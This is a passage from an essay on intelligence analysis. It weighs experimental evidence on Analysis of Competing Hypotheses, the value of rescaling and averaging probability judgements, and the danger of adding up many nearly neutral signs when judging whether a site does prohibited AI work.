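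The researchers could not measure accuracy, because there was no true answer, so they measured coherence, meaning whether people's judgements agreed with one another and with the rules of probability. ACH did not improve coherence on any measure. Both groups gave the two answers probabilities that added up to well over 100%. Both were also too cautious in their conclusions. Based on their own assessments of the evidence, their answers should have been 33 percentage points from 50% on average, but they were only 13 points away after the researchers adjusted the probabilities to total 100%. Participants in the Michigan experiments with invented crisis reports had been too cautious in the same way.

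The study also included pairs of cases with the same structure but the two labels swapped. ACH users' answers to the two cases in a pair differed by 22 points on average and the other group's by 18, a gap that chance might just explain. Karvetski and Mandel mention another experiment in which ACH users treated two perfectly correlated clues as independent, which is like counting a leak and a newspaper's retelling of it as two separate pieces of evidence.

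### Correcting and averaging the answers

Two simple corrections worked better than ACH in the 2018 study. The analysts had given the four tribes probabilities that added up to 177% on average in the ACH group and 154% in the other group. One correction, adjusting each analyst's figures to total 100%, cut the average error from 23 points to 15.

An agency could rescale the probabilities for any set of exclusive hypotheses so that they total 100%. If an analyst gives a site a 60% chance of being commercial, 50% of doing permitted military work and 40% of doing prohibited work, the total is 150%. Dividing each figure by 1.5 gives 40%, 33% and 27%. A minister who saw only the original 40% for prohibited work would be more worried than the analyst's judgements justified.

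The second correction, averaging the adjusted figures of all 50 analysts, brought the error down to 9 points. Together the two corrections removed 61% of the original error. Most of the gain from averaging could be achieved with as few as three analysts.

The 61% needs some caution because averaging also reduced the error of randomly generated answers. Averages of random answers approach 25% for each tribe, which happens to be fairly close to the correct answer in this problem. But averaging also improved how the analysts' answers ranked the tribes, which it did not do for random answers. Even so, after two statistical corrections, the answers of 50 trained analysts were only about as close to the correct probabilities as the population shares alone. Researchers would need to test many more problems to learn how much averaging usually helps.

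Averaging also removes only the errors that differ between analysts. If all of them believe that ordinary companies never buy radio shielding, their average will contain the same mistake.

Training in probability may help as well. Karvetski and Mandel describe an earlier study by Mandel in which analysts learned to draw trees that divide an imaginary population into groups, much like the table of 100 prohibited and 1,900 civilian sites. The share of analysts who consistently chose the hypothesis to which they had given the higher probability rose from 53% before the training to 83% afterwards, though greater consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy.

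Agencies could give language models the same tests before letting them weigh evidence for analysts. The tribe problem would be an easy first test, as long as the testers changed the numbers so that a model couldn't reproduce a published answer. Averaging several answers from one model would probably help less than averaging answers from several analysts, because the model's answers may share mistakes.

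### What supporters of ACH can reply

In the 2018 data, analysts ranked hypotheses about equally well with and without ACH. The average correlation between their ranking and the correct one was 0.29 with ACH and 0.24 without. This weakens one reply the critics anticipate, that ACH is meant to rank hypotheses, not to produce accurate probabilities.

Supporters could also blame the training, which lasted only half a day, since most analysts skipped steps after it. Nobody compared short training with long, so the data can't show whether longer training would have helped. But the half-day course was the agency's regular one, so the result does apply to ACH as that agency taught it. More practice at counting minuses wouldn't have separated the three tied tribes, although it might help with other problems.

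The objection that the tasks were artificial is harder to dismiss. Mandel and colleagues answer that real problems are murkier, so a method that fails on a tidy problem is unlikely to succeed on them. But the tidy problem left out much of what ACH is for. Heuer wanted analysts to list hypotheses they would otherwise miss and to watch for planted evidence. The researchers supplied all four hypotheses, and the story included a truth serum so that participants didn't have to consider whether anyone was lying. Testing whether ACH helps people find hypotheses they would otherwise miss would require a problem whose right answer most people don't think of.

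ACH might also be worth using for the record it leaves, even if it doesn't improve the conclusion. In Dhami and colleagues' study, the final conclusion matched the preceding table for only 16 of the 25 ACH users, so an auditor who followed the table would often have reached a different conclusion. Among the other participants, the conclusion matched the earlier working for all 16 whose work the researchers could check. However, 15 ACH users checked how far their conclusion depended on particular assumptions, which an auditor would want to see, and only one of the others did. Neither study tested Heuer's claim that two analysts who disagree can use the table to find out where, so the record could have value that these experiments didn't measure.

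If ACH helps analysts sort evidence but doesn't improve their conclusions, an agency could have them sort the evidence with ACH and then use a formula to combine it. The CIA divided the work in a similar way in its trials of Bayes' theorem. The tribe experiment doesn't show whether this would work, because the analysts were given the probabilities and didn't have to estimate them.

### Signs that are nearly neutral

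Many of the signs of AI work have likelihood ratios close to 1, where small errors of judgement matter most. In the pot problem, 66% of Shell Island pots have a wide mouth, compared with 61% of Coral Island pots, so a wide mouth slightly favours Shell Island. Suppose a diver estimates both figures from memory, with independent errors of typically 10 percentage points each. The diver will then think that a wide mouth favours Coral Island about 36% of the time. If the true figures were 60% and 30%, the diver would get the direction wrong only about 2% of the time.

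Averaging helps if the errors are independent. With nine divers, the chance of getting the wide mouth backwards falls to about 14%. But the graffiti study suggests that people tend to err in a particular direction. Karvetski and Mandel looked at how the ACH users scored informants whose claims the users themselves judged as likely to be false as true. Such a claim should carry no weight, but on average the users gave it about 30% of the weight of a claim that was certain to be true, in favour of what the informant had said. The researchers didn't collect these scores from the other group, so ACH may not be the cause.

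The participants thought that informants with the lowest grade in the study, whose reliability "cannot be judged", would be right only 44% of the time on average. Such an informant's claim that the suspect is a gang member is therefore weak evidence that he isn't one. Yet the line the researchers fitted to the scores implies that people would treat the claim as evidence of membership unless the informant was right less than about 27% of the time. That figure is rough because the scores varied a lot around the line, but it suggests that people can interpret nearly neutral evidence in the wrong direction even when they have just estimated its reliability themselves.

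*Diagnosticity and the base rate effect* describes a related finding, that people can give evidence that strongly suggests one category more weight than the base rates, even when that evidence is almost worthless. A dossier on an AI site could contain plenty of such evidence, like the fence, the state award or the anonymous job advert.

Errors in the same direction add up quickly. In the table below, an analyst starts from the usual probability of 5% and misjudges each of ten independent signs by the same amount, although all ten are neutral.

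| Ratio the analyst gives each sign | Combined ratio | Probability of prohibited work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 1.8% |
| 1.0 (correct) | 1 | 5% |
| 1.1 | 2.6 | 12% |
| 1.2 | 6.2 | 25% |
| 1.3 | 13.8 | 42% |

Few people could tell a likelihood ratio of 1.2 from a ratio of 1 by intuition. A ratio of 1.2 equals about 0.8 decibans, less than the smallest change that Turing thought anyone could notice. Yet mistaking 1 for 1.2 ten times raises the estimated probability fivefold.

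Leaving the weak signs out is much safer. An analyst who ignored ten independent signs as informative as the fence would put the probability only about 3 percentage points too low, while the mistake this avoids could add 20 points or more. Leaving them out also removes details that might dilute a strong sign.

People can use a weak sign if somebody has counted how often it occurs. The Bletchley Park codebreakers could use very weak clues because they knew how often each one occurred. Nobody has figures that good for large computing clusters, so an analyst can't even tell whether a large cluster is evidence of prohibited work or of civilian frontier work.
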